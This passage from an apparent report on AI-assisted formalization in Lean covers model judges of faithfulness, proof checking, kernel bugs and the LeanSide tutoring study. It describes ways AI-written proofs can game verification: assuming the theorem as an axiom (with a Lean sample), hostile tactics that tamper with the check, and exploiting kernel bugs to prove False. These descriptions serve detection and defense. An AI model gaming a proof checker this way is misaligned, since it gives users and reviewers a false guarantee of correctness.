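These searches examine only the formal statement, so they can't replace a reader who compares it with the source. The reader can be a person or another model, and it helps to have both. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people wrote in Lean and reviewed before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited them. The models found nothing significant in 32. In 7, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. In the other 11, the formalization contained a mistake that the human reviewers had missed. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's much larger collection of open problems in Lean, had merged 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements by October 2026.

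Models judge hard cases poorly. *Sage* (2026) compared an automated judge with the majority view of three people who knew Lean, on 45 formalizations chosen to be difficult, and the two agreed on 71.1 percent. Mickus and Petkevičius quote results for two newer judges. Of the statements Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as correctly formalized, 17.9 percent were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol never passed an incorrect formalization, but it passed only 52.4 percent of the correct ones. For someone who intends to build on the theorem, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are much less harmful.

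### How often the statement is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks in algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system had to translate the statements into Lean without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

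| System | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search tools | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback from Lean | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, feedback and drafts from another model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

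GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer models. The agent with every tool produced 198 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 67 of them. Three people read those 67 and confirmed 54 as real errors, including the matrix exercise. In another, the textbook condition applied to every loop in a region, but the agent wrote a condition that a constant loop always satisfies, which made half the theorem trivial.

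To test the judges, Zhang and colleagues compared them with three human reviewers on a random sample of statements that another system had formalized. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 statements, or 91.5 percent. People agreed with about 96 percent of the judges' acceptances but only 77 to 81 percent of their rejections. Pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other 76 to 91 percent of the time, so the judges were about as consistent with people as people were with one another. On the matrix exercise, the three reviewers gave scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini gave 10.

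Feedback from Lean raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number judged faithful from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and were judged unfaithful from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until the errors stop can remove the part that caused them, even if that part mattered. Among agents with this feedback, 82.9 percent of the statements were faithful when the run took one or two steps, against 11.5 percent when it took 19 to 24. Hard statements also take longer, so the length of a run isn't the only cause, but a statement that needed twenty steps deserves a careful reading.

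Newer models change what a judge's rejection is worth. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the compiling statements from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review by two strong models classified only 4 of those as translation errors. Most of the others were the judge's own mistakes, and some came from textbook statements that were defective to begin with. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it misses. The fraction of rejections that are real errors is then

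$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If a check rejects 10 percent of correct statements and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how often the system is wrong. When the system gets 30 percent of its statements wrong, 79 percent of the rejections are real errors, but when it gets 1 percent wrong, only 8 percent are. A person who sees a dozen false alarms in a row will probably stop reading them and miss the next real error.

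These figures don't give the newer models' true error rate, because nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the rise from about 20 percent to 83 percent in one attempt is large, and the models are now mostly reliable on textbook exercises. Research statements are harder because they may need definitions that no library contains.

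### When nobody has read the library

Meta's Atlas library relies on machine judgment at a much larger scale. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of thousands of agents that turned 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). Language models judged whether the declarations were faithful to the textbooks. According to a presentation from Meta (2026), the code is not up to Mathlib's standard, and people still need to standardize the results. The agents may also have defined the same things twice, because they formalized most of the books in isolation. Meta wants Lean experts to help check faithfulness and stop agents from cheating.

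If the judges for Atlas were as accurate as those in *Beyond Compilation*, where people disagreed with roughly 4 percent of the acceptances, about 1,900 of the declarations would be wrong. The estimate is crude because the judges and the books differ, and because many of the declarations are helper lemmas whose exact wording doesn't matter. A wrong definition matters more, because it changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

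Definitions were also the weak point in a smaller case that an expert did read closely. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) follows a development of about 5,000 lines, written mostly by an agent, from its first version without `sorry` through a week of expert review. The reviewer found dozens of narrow and often unnecessary definitions. Most of the intermediate results were too specific to reuse, and the proofs repeatedly unfolded definitions instead of using general lemmas about them. None of this made the main theorem false, but it made the code a poor foundation for further work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, seven people with long experience of Lean, raise the same concern on a larger scale. They favour a major formalization effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

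### What a passed check does establish

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, almost half of them with Lean code. Buzzard wrote a post about "the proof is checked in Lean" in response. He proposes asking four questions about any Lean code, especially when an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

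Many of the OpenAI results had not yet been through these tests in November, although Buzzard had no reason to think they would fail. About 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code do fail the test on the statement, because the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead.

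Reading the statement can be a large job. Axiom Math's formal classification of the finite simple groups has a short final statement, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what it means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He argues that the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument for the classification because the theorem gives a complete list, so a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. The argument doesn't help when a statement is too weak, since a proof of "a prime exists" is no evidence that anyone wrote down the right theorem.

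A reader can skip most of the code. Mickus and Petkevičius separate the definitions that a statement depends on, which someone must check, from the lemmas used only in its proof. Those lemmas can be odd without causing a problem, because the kernel has checked that they lead to the conclusion. *Lean Atlas* (2026), a tool unrelated to Meta's library, picks out the definitions that need reading. These need careful reading because if a project defined its own `prime` to mean "at least 2", Commelin's second statement would look correct but prove almost nothing.

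Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean files can execute arbitrary programs, including ones that delete files.

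When the code has compiled, the command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem takes for granted. For their proof of the square-root inequality, Mickus and Petkevičius got:

```
'am_gm' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Ordinary mathematics uses Lean's three standard axioms all the time. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. If a theorem depends on a `sorry`, even in a lemma several files away, its list of axioms also includes `sorryAx`. The tactic `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code instead of the kernel, adds its own entry.

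The list also exposes a trick that needs no `sorry`:

```lean
axiom helper : ∀ (p : ℕ), ∃ (q : ℕ), Nat.Prime q ∧ q > p

theorem infinite_primes : ∀ (p : ℕ), ∃ (q : ℕ), Nat.Prime q ∧ q > p := helper
```

The model has assumed the theorem under another name. Lean compiles this without complaint, but `helper` appears in the list of axioms.

Even an accurate list of a proof's axioms can change with a new version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's four questions to 26 Lean files behind a website that an AI model writes. The latest version of Lean could no longer compile two of the files, and eight theorems in the others now listed `Classical.choice`, contrary to what the site's pages stated. The theorems and proofs had not changed, but the newer Lean proved one small fact differently. The extra axiom is harmless, but anyone who reports a check should name the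 version of Lean they used. More importantly, thirteen descriptions on the site claimed more than the files proved, which no Lean command would have revealed.

A checked formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof that came with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up don't correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a reader who wants to learn from the written argument needs a separate check of its steps. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. So no program can translate every text faithfully. This is less discouraging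 for a conversation, where the model can ask the author what they meant.

### Replaying the proof

The usual sign that Lean has accepted a theorem is a pair of blue check marks in the editor. Lean's manual recommends them for everyday use, but it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and sets out stricter checks for those. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed the check marks appearing beside a few lines of nonsense. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel.

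A Lean file can define its own tactics, which run in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile one can tamper with the result of the check. Replay avoids this by checking the finished proof with a fresh copy of the kernel outside that process.

One tool, SafeVerify, replays the proof in the kernel, checks that each declaration has the type it should have, and rejects any axiom outside an approved list, according to *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026). Its entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes it as protection against manipulation by programs, added axioms and faulty tactics. It can't protect against a bad theorem statement, so Patel and colleagues' system keeps a separate "audited" mark that only a person can set.

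Comparator, a newer tool, works from two files. One, the challenge, contains the trusted statement, and the other contains the model's solution. The settings, as Reservoir documents them, name the files, the theorems and the permitted axioms. For the student in the even-numbers example they might be:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["sum_of_evens"],
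  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

The challenge is the statement that the student read and approved at the start, still ending in `sorry`. The model can rewrite its own file any number of times, but if it drops a 2 from the theorem or adds an assumption, the solution no longer matches the challenge and comparator rejects it. Reading the statement is therefore the student's most important step in the conversation, since everything afterwards is automatic. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, expect learning to read Lean to become more useful as writing it becomes less necessary.

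### When the kernel itself is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what happened.

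The bug was in how the kernel checks nested inductive types. An inductive type is one whose members are built up by fixed rules. A tree, for example, may be a node that holds a list of smaller trees, and this type is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. To check a nested type, the kernel converts it into a simpler auxiliary one. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its rules mentioned, the conversion dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof hid a badly formed expression in the parameter and used it to prove `False`, the statement that is never true. Any statement can be proved from `False`, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

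Nanoda did check that parameter, but its old version had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Comparator on its own could not block the disproof, because it replays proofs in the same faulty kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug, which Lean (2026) had patched on 22 July. That bug was less serious because comparator did block it.

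De Moura concluded from this that independent kernels still work if they are up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, a proof assistant that doesn't need to store complete proof objects, was unconvinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported some. OpenAI had helped search the Lean kernel for bugs with a model specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every one that turned up. Because people had gone looking for these bugs, they are better evidence that a second kernel can catch false proofs than that it does so in ordinary use. However, Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug whose false proof nanoda also accepted.

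By October, Lean included four extra kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of `False`. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) gives the remaining assumptions, which are that set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked the consistency proof correctly, and that the compiler that builds con-leche has no bugs that affect it. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, guards against compiler bugs, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share one.

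When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) also considers whether agents might look for kernel bugs to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not yet seen one try this without being told to.

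## Can the machine check an argument written in ordinary language?

Lean can accept a theorem without checking the argument that someone wrote for it, as with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Suppose the student from the even-numbers example writes "m = 2a and n = 2b, so the sum is 2ab, which is even." The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong. A model that only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts can cite `Even.add` from Mathlib, and the student will never hear about the mistake. To check an argument, a system has to translate each step into Lean as the person wrote it, including any errors, and then run Lean on the translation.

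### Early tutors and restricted languages

Researchers worked on checking arguments written in ordinary language long before language models could write Lean. In the DIALOG project of the early 2000s, Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues wanted a program that would discuss proofs with students in natural language. To find out what students would write, they ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which people stand in for the parts of a program that don't exist yet. Thirty-seven students proved facts about relations through a mock-up, while four experienced tutors wrote the replies and rated every step for correctness, size and relevance.

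*Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) describes tutoring dialogues in which students left much unsaid. A relation is a set of ordered pairs. Its inverse R⁻¹ swaps the members of each pair, and the composition R∘S contains (x, y) when some z exists with (x, z) in R and (z, y) in S. The students had to prove that (R∘S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹∘R⁻¹. One began with "let (x, y) ∈ (R∘S)⁻¹", and the tutor marked this correct, but a formal proof needs much more. Two sets are equal when each contains the other, so the proof has two parts, and the student had started one without saying which. Other students wrote only a formula, which could have been a fact they had just derived or a goal they were about to prove.

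Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller built a checker on the proof assistant Ωmega that filled such gaps by search. From the current state of the proof, it tried chains of up to four inferences, each applying a definition, a theorem or a known fact, and looked for one that reached what the student had written. If several did, it kept them all, because a later step might show which one the student meant. On 144 recorded steps from the exercise above, it accepted 113 of the 116 that the tutors had marked correct and rejected all 28 that they had marked incorrect. This is an excellent result, but it covers only one exercise and only the checking. The component for turning students' sentences into formal input did not exist.

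They also had trouble deciding how large a step may be, which is still a problem. While proving that (R∪S)∘T = (R∘T)∪(S∘T), a student wrote that some x satisfies (a, x) ∈ R∪S and (x, b) ∈ T. The tutor rated this correct and relevant but "too coarse-grained", and asked what it followed from. The student had not first stated that (a, b) ∈ (R∪S)∘T. *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation* (2009), another paper from the project, calls the appropriate size of a step its granularity and describes an attempt to learn it from examples.

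In ordinary theorem proving, a valid proof can have steps of any size. A tutor has to limit their size, because a strong enough prover would accept the whole theorem as a single step. But four tutors agreed only moderately on which sizes were appropriate. For steps that used exactly one definition or theorem, one tutor judged the size appropriate 96 percent of the time and another 69 percent.

Other researchers got around the translation problem by restricting what a student may write. Sentences in a controlled natural language look like ordinary mathematics but follow a fixed grammar that a program can read. Verbose Lean, by the mathematician Patrick Massot, gives Lean's tactics such a grammar in English and French, and *Waterproof* (2022) describes a similar language built on Rocq. Diproche, a German system for first-semester students, checks steps with an automatic prover. When a step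 fails, it can retry the step with deliberately false rules, such as a distributive law that would turn (a + b)² into a² + b². If the step passes with a false rule, that rule is a good guess at the student's misconception.

These programs never misread a sentence they accept, but students have to discover which sentences those are. Miller (2025), in *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, calls this the "guess the grammar" problem. Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux (2025), in their survey *Proof Assistants for Teaching*, report that Massot says his language is no easier to learn than ordinary Lean, though it helps students move on to handwritten proofs. They also point out that students generally can't use the error messages of proof assistants, so students learn only whether a step passed.

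Language models remove the need for a fixed grammar. *LeanTutor* (2026) let students write proofs in their own words and hid the Lean translation from them completely. But when Lean rejects a step, the mistake may be in the student's reasoning or in the translation, and a student who never sees the translation can't tell which.

### How LeanSide follows a student's steps

LeanSide (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group at Berkeley, is designed for undergraduates who know no Lean. The student types a proof or uploads a photograph of a handwritten one, and LeanSide displays each step next to its own interpretation in ordinary mathematical language. Steps that Lean has verified get a green mark, and the others get a message about what went wrong. The student then revises the proof and tries again. A button opens the Lean code.

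Nobody tried LeanSide on the even-numbers theorem, but the wrong argument above can illustrate its pipeline. Suppose the student writes, "Let m = 2a and n = 2b. Then it equals 2ab, which is even."

A language model first resolves the ambiguities, one kind at a time. Here it takes the word "it" to mean m + n, and LeanSide highlights the word so that the student can see the guess. The model then sorts the text into declarations and assertions. A declaration sets something up, as "Let m = 2a and n = 2b" does. Other declarations give a strategy, state the goal, repeat a known fact or restate the conclusion. The rest of the sentence is assertion, which claims that something follows. Finally, the model splits the assertions into the smallest steps at the student's level of detail, each with a starting point, a conclusion and the evidence that connects them. The two steps here are that m + n = 2ab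 and that 2ab is even.

A second module, the scaffolder, turns each step into a separate lemma and leaves the proof as `sorry`:

```lean
lemma step_1 (m n a b : ℤ) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a * b) := by sorry

lemma step_2 (m n a b : ℤ) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, 2 * (a * b) = 2 * c := by sorry
```

The declarations have become the assumptions `hm` and `hn` of both lemmas. Lean compiles the file even though `step_1` is false. Writing the statements before trying to prove anything keeps the student's argument intact, because a model that wrote statements and proofs together might change a statement to make its proof work.

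A third module then tries to prove the lemmas, using the loop of attempts and error messages described earlier. It proves `step_2` at once, with ab as the witness. Every attempt at `step_1` fails, and when the attempts run out, LeanSide reports a problem with that step. The student now knows that the mistake is in m + n = 2ab and not in the remark that 2ab is even. A prover given only the theorem could not have found the mistake, because the theorem itself is correct.

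LeanSide tries to assemble the lemmas into a proof of the whole theorem only if every step passes. The assembly can fail even when every lemma is true, because the student may not have finished the proof.

### A small library that sets the step size

A tutor has to answer quickly, so Guo and colleagues used fast language models for the proving. Because these are worse at mathematics than slower models, the team gave them a small library of lemmas for each of the course's problems. Some are rubric lemmas, which correspond to the points an instructor would award marks for. The others are small facts that a student needn't write down but that the models often failed to prove.

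To build the library, Guo and colleagues had stronger models prove the rubric lemmas, tested the library on full-mark answers from old exams, and added a supporting lemma wherever the prover got stuck. For one problem they automated the whole process, and two researchers then reviewed the result.

LeanSide also uses the rubric lemmas to measure granularity. If proving a student's step takes more than one of them, LeanSide accepts the step but warns that it is a large jump. If completing the assembled proof takes more than two, LeanSide treats the proof as unfinished and turns the missing lemmas into hints about what to do next. Otherwise, it counts the proof as complete, though it may suggest ways to make it more rigorous.

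This resembles what Autexier and colleagues found when they trained programs to imitate their tutors. On the steps where at least three of the four tutors agreed, the most informative feature was the number of inferences in a step. LeanSide uses a coarser and more practical measure, the number of the instructor's marking points that the student has skipped. This requires someone to prepare a library for every problem.

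### Why the feedback model never sees the proof

The last module, the informalizer, translates the lemmas and Lean's error messages back into ordinary language. Guo and colleagues gave it the Lean code, the errors, and instructions about the course's notation, but not the student's own text.

They did this to find out how much Lean contributes. A good language model that read the proof could often explain the mistake without Lean's help, so a useful message would not show whether formal checking was worth the effort. The model could also report errors that Lean had not found, and some of those reports would be wrong.

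As in EconCSLib's reviews of theorem statements, the arrangement also stops the model from repeating the original wording, which would make a mistranslated step look faithful.

The drawback is that the messages are less helpful than they could be. Guo and colleagues describe a student who spent extra time searching the lecture notes to make sense of LeanSide's message. When they gave ChatGPT the same problem and answer, it identified the flaw at a higher level, closer to what a human tutor would have done.

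### Twenty-three sessions in a linear algebra course

Guo and colleagues released 14 problems on LeanSide over 13 weeks of an advanced linear algebra course and invited students to individual two-hour sessions, with one point of extra credit for attending. Of the 27 sessions, 23 were usable. Most participants studied computer science, and 22 had used LeanSide before. None could have written even a simple Lean proof unaided. For the first hour and a half, students worked on problems they had not yet tried in LeanSide, with lecture notes and a search engine but no AI tools.

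The students submitted 137 proofs. Two researchers who knew the course judged every step, compared their judgments on a fifth of the sessions, and took disagreements to the instructor. By their count, 56 proofs were correct, 57 contained at least one error, and 24 had no errors but were incomplete.

LeanSide misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or about 2 percent, and 22 of 117 incorrect steps, or nearly 19 percent. The higher error rate on incorrect steps is unfortunate, because those are the ones the student most needs to see reproduced exactly. Still, LeanSide reproduced most steps of both kinds faithfully, including the mistakes in the incorrect ones, which neither a fixed grammar nor a prover working on the theorem alone could have done with free text.

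LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, or 4 percent. Usually the student had used an uncommon strategy that the library didn't cover. Other students introduced a variable without saying what it was. A student might write P = UΣV, for instance, without stating that U, Σ and V are matrices of certain sizes, which any classmate would assume. The scaffolder could then declare them to be ordinary numbers.

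The average submission had more than eight steps, so even a 4 percent error rate per step affects many proofs. If the errors were independent, about 28 percent of correct eight-step proofs would contain at least one false alarm. LeanSide actually raised false alarms in 11 of the 56 correct proofs, or 20 percent, and wrongly called another 4 incomplete, so roughly one correct proof in four didn't get through on that attempt. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce this, which seems likely, since better provers already exist and speed was the main reason for not using them.

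False approval was much rarer. Lean can't accept a proof of a wrong step once it has become a wrong lemma, and only one wrong step got a green mark. LeanSide had classified it as a repetition of a known fact, which it treats as a declaration and marks green without checking.

The researchers also judged whether each message explained the problem in the way a human collaborator would:

| Message | When it appears | Judged understandable |
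|---|---|---|
| Step error | Lean has not verified a step | 61 of 97 (63%) |
| Continuation error | every step passes, but LeanSide can't assemble a complete proof | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Continuation hint | LeanSide can complete the proof, but too much of it is missing | 11 of 13 (85%) |

Thirteen messages is a small sample, but the last two rows differ greatly, and the reason is clear. Both kinds of message go to students whose steps are all correct but whose proofs are unfinished. The hints come from the rubric lemmas, which people wrote for this course, while the continuation errors come from wherever Lean got stuck.

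Guo and colleagues classified 87 revisions, excluding final submissions. About 59 percent led to progress. In another 29 percent, the student got stuck, went in a wrong direction or gained nothing. In the remaining 13 percent, the student suspected that LeanSide was wrong and either resubmitted the same proof or added detail to help it.

A typical success came from a problem about symmetric matrices. For such a matrix A, the largest value of xᵀAx over unit vectors x is the largest eigenvalue, reached when x points along the matching eigenvector. The problem was to find the largest value when x must also be orthogonal to that eigenvector. If A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, for example, the maximum drops from 3 to 1. One student claimed that the maximum was still at least the largest eigenvalue. After reading LeanSide's message that the restriction should give a smaller value, the student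 immediately saw the oversight and changed strategy.

The 59 percent is hard to interpret because no comparison group worked on the same problems without LeanSide. Some of the progress also came from textbooks and web searches, which students used when a message confused them. Comparisons of chat tutors without a checker to other kinds of help come later in this report. The sessions do show clearly that the approach fails mostly in two places.

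### When the translation repairs the mistake

Suppose Q is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and a proof needs the product QᵀQ, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q. The student forgets the transpose and writes QQ. That product exists only when m equals n, and Lean includes the dimensions of a matrix in its type:

```lean
open Matrix

variable {m n : ℕ} (Q : Matrix (Fin m) (Fin n) ℝ)

#check Q * Q     -- error
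#check Qᵀ * Q    -- an n × n matrix
```

The scaffolder could translate the false claim m + n = 2ab into Lean because it is still a well-formed statement. A claim about QQ is not well-formed, so it won't compile even with `sorry` in place of a proof. When Lean returns an error, the scaffolder tries again, and the easiest way to remove the error is to add the transpose. It does so despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, mistakes included. The prover then proves the corrected step, and the student's mistaken step gets a green mark.

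Small errors of this sort caused twelve of the unfaithful translations. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in theorem statements. Compiler feedback helps in finding a proof of a fixed statement, but it is a bad guide for deciding what someone meant, because what they meant may not compile.

Students caught these repairs by reading LeanSide's version of the step, which contained a transpose that theirs lacked. In 11 revisions, the difference led them to their own mistake. The faulty translation therefore helped them correct their work, but if the Lean had been hidden and nothing shown in its place, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

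LeanSide's wording seldom matched the student's, even when its translation was faithful, so students needed some mathematical judgment to decide whether two different-looking formulas meant the same thing. Their decisions agreed with the experts' on 87 percent of the faithful steps and 83 percent of the unfaithful ones. This is impressive for people who can't write Lean, but the sessions made the task easier than it would be for a student working alone, because a researcher asked after each round of feedback whether every translation matched what the student had meant.

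Guo and colleagues describe three cases in which a student overlooked an unfaithful step despite the reminders, usually because it had a green mark. All three led to wasted revisions. Students looked first at the steps with error messages. An unfaithful early step can also stop a later, correct one from passing, and the student then looks for a mistake in the wrong place.

Some unfaithful translations were useful. When a student wrote something vague, LeanSide often turned it into a more definite claim. On the eigenvalue problem, one student argued loosely that a vector spreads its weight over the eigenvalues and does best by putting most of it on the largest. LeanSide translated this into precise statements about the weights and the constraint they satisfy, which pointed to a rigorous proof, and the student thought the result was more robust. This might count as an error in a strict test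 of faithfulness, but in a conversation it is more like a colleague asking "do you mean this?", provided the student notices that the claim has changed.

LeanSide now requires students to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" beside every step before handing in an assignment. Students usually left this until they had fixed all the errors, so it protects the final proof but not the earlier revisions. Guo and colleagues considered asking for confirmation before showing any results, but decided this would be tedious because most translations are right. They have also built a version that asks a follow-up question when a step is ambiguous, but have not evaluated it. This version looks more promising because it would interrupt students only where there is doubt.

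### When the message is more detailed than the argument

The other failure happens after a faithful translation. Lean checks every small obligation in a proof and reports the one it could not verify, which may be something the student would never think of as a step.

One student, working on the full version of the eigenvalue problem, wrote down several of the given conditions and didn't know how to go on. All of them were fine, so LeanSide tried to assemble a proof, failed, and returned a message about a "conjugate transpose". This operation transposes a matrix and replaces each entry by its complex conjugate. The course used only real matrices, for which this is the same as the ordinary transpose, so the student had no reason to know the term. The student needed an idea for how to continue, but the message described a detail of the formal proof.

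The student decided that it couldn't be relevant, because the course had used only real numbers, and submitted the same text again. This time the assembly succeeded, and LeanSide gave a useful hint. The two runs differed only because the models inside LeanSide don't produce the same output every time, so resubmitting an unchanged proof, normally a waste of effort, was the right thing to do here.

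Students recognized such messages because the content lay outside the course or concerned much smaller steps than their own. They recognized wrong rejections mostly by checking the step themselves. One explained that it is much easier to be sure of a single step than of a whole proof, so if a step was clearly right, the error had to be the system's. Overall, students agreed with the experts on 99 percent of LeanSide's inaccurate feedback and 91 percent of its accurate feedback, so they were more likely to doubt a correct verdict than to believe a wrong one.

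Obscure messages probably account for some of that doubt. A student who had used the norm of a matrix, written ‖Q‖, got a message from LeanSide that this was not a defined operation. The student was sure that it was, searched the web, and found an AI-generated summary whose opening supported this. The student read the rest of the summary only after getting another message, that a matrix and a single number cannot be equal. The rest explained that a matrix has several norms and that one must specify which. LeanSide was right, but its message didn't mention the choice of norm, which was the one fact that would have helped.

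Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger prover would not fix this, because the messages come from how formal proofs work. They suggest looking for counterexamples instead. For the student who wrote m + n = 2ab, the message could be that the claim fails when a and b are both 1, which is easy to check. Autexier and colleagues proposed much the same thing in 2012, with programs that search for small examples in which a step is false. A language model could also write a higher-level explanation, which Lean would check before the student sees it.

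Students with no plan for the proof got the least out of LeanSide. Some listed every fact that might be relevant, which didn't help because LeanSide doesn't distinguish useful facts from merely true ones. If a true fact had nothing to do with the expected solutions, the library might not cover it, and LeanSide would mark it as unverified. The student could then conclude that a textbook theorem was false. The tutors in the DIALOG experiment rated relevance separately from correctness for this reason. The Ωmega tutor also had a better way to help students who were stuck. It computed a complete proof from the student's current position, organized from general strategy down to single inferences, and gave the most general hint first, such as to work backwards from the goal.

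### Trust and the right amount of detail

Students became more confident in a verified proof when they went through its steps and saw that each one matched what they had meant. Verification alone did not reassure them. One student had rated their confidence in a proof at 2 out of 5 and was merely surprised when LeanSide accepted it. This is sensible, since acceptance means little until the translation is known to be right. Confidence rose most where a student had suspected a gap and LeanSide accepted the step but added a warning that filled the gap.

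The Lean code helped very few of them. At the end of the sessions, the researchers showed each student the code for one of their steps and explained the basic syntax. Twenty of the 23 said that it was good to know the code was there but that they got nothing they needed from it. The other three learned something from the comments the model had written in the code. One discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason they had in mind. Another found that the prover had used the final conclusion to justify a step, so the argument was circular. Neither problem would have shown up as an error, because both lemmas had valid proofs.

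Students also used the large-jump warnings in a way the designers had not expected. If a student wrote the theorem's conclusion as the last step without arguing for it, the prover could sometimes prove it anyway, particularly on the easier problems, and the warning then listed the missing reasoning. This list served as a hint for an unfinished proof, but it also makes it easy to get the outline of a solution from LeanSide without having an idea of one's own. Autexier and colleagues had warned that students might rely on the prover's power, and a limit on step size only partly prevents this if students who exceed it are shown an explanation.

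The study is limited because its participants were volunteers from one university, mostly in computing, and its problems came from linear algebra and optimization, where the translation and proving modules work best. The translator would probably make more errors with people who write less precisely. The rates would also change with newer models, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact percentages.

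Guo and colleagues list automatic detection of the right granularity, or level of detail, as an open problem. Students learn it from lectures, classmates and marked homework without anyone spelling it out, while LeanSide needed people to write or review lemmas for every exercise. A course has a marking scheme to start from, but nobody writes down a rubric for research, where two specialists can settle in one line what a graduate student would need a page for. In large formalization projects, people usually deal with this by writing a blueprint, which fixes the size of each lemma before anyone tries to prove it.

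## How do a person and a team of agents share a long proof?

The student in the even-numbers example can find any earlier remark by scrolling up, but a chat is a poor place to keep a research proof, which may need hundreds of lemmas and weeks of work. Messages appear in chronological order, not in the order in which the results depend on one another. If the model states a lemma in message 12 and corrects it in message 40, both versions stay in the chat, and nothing marks the first as wrong.

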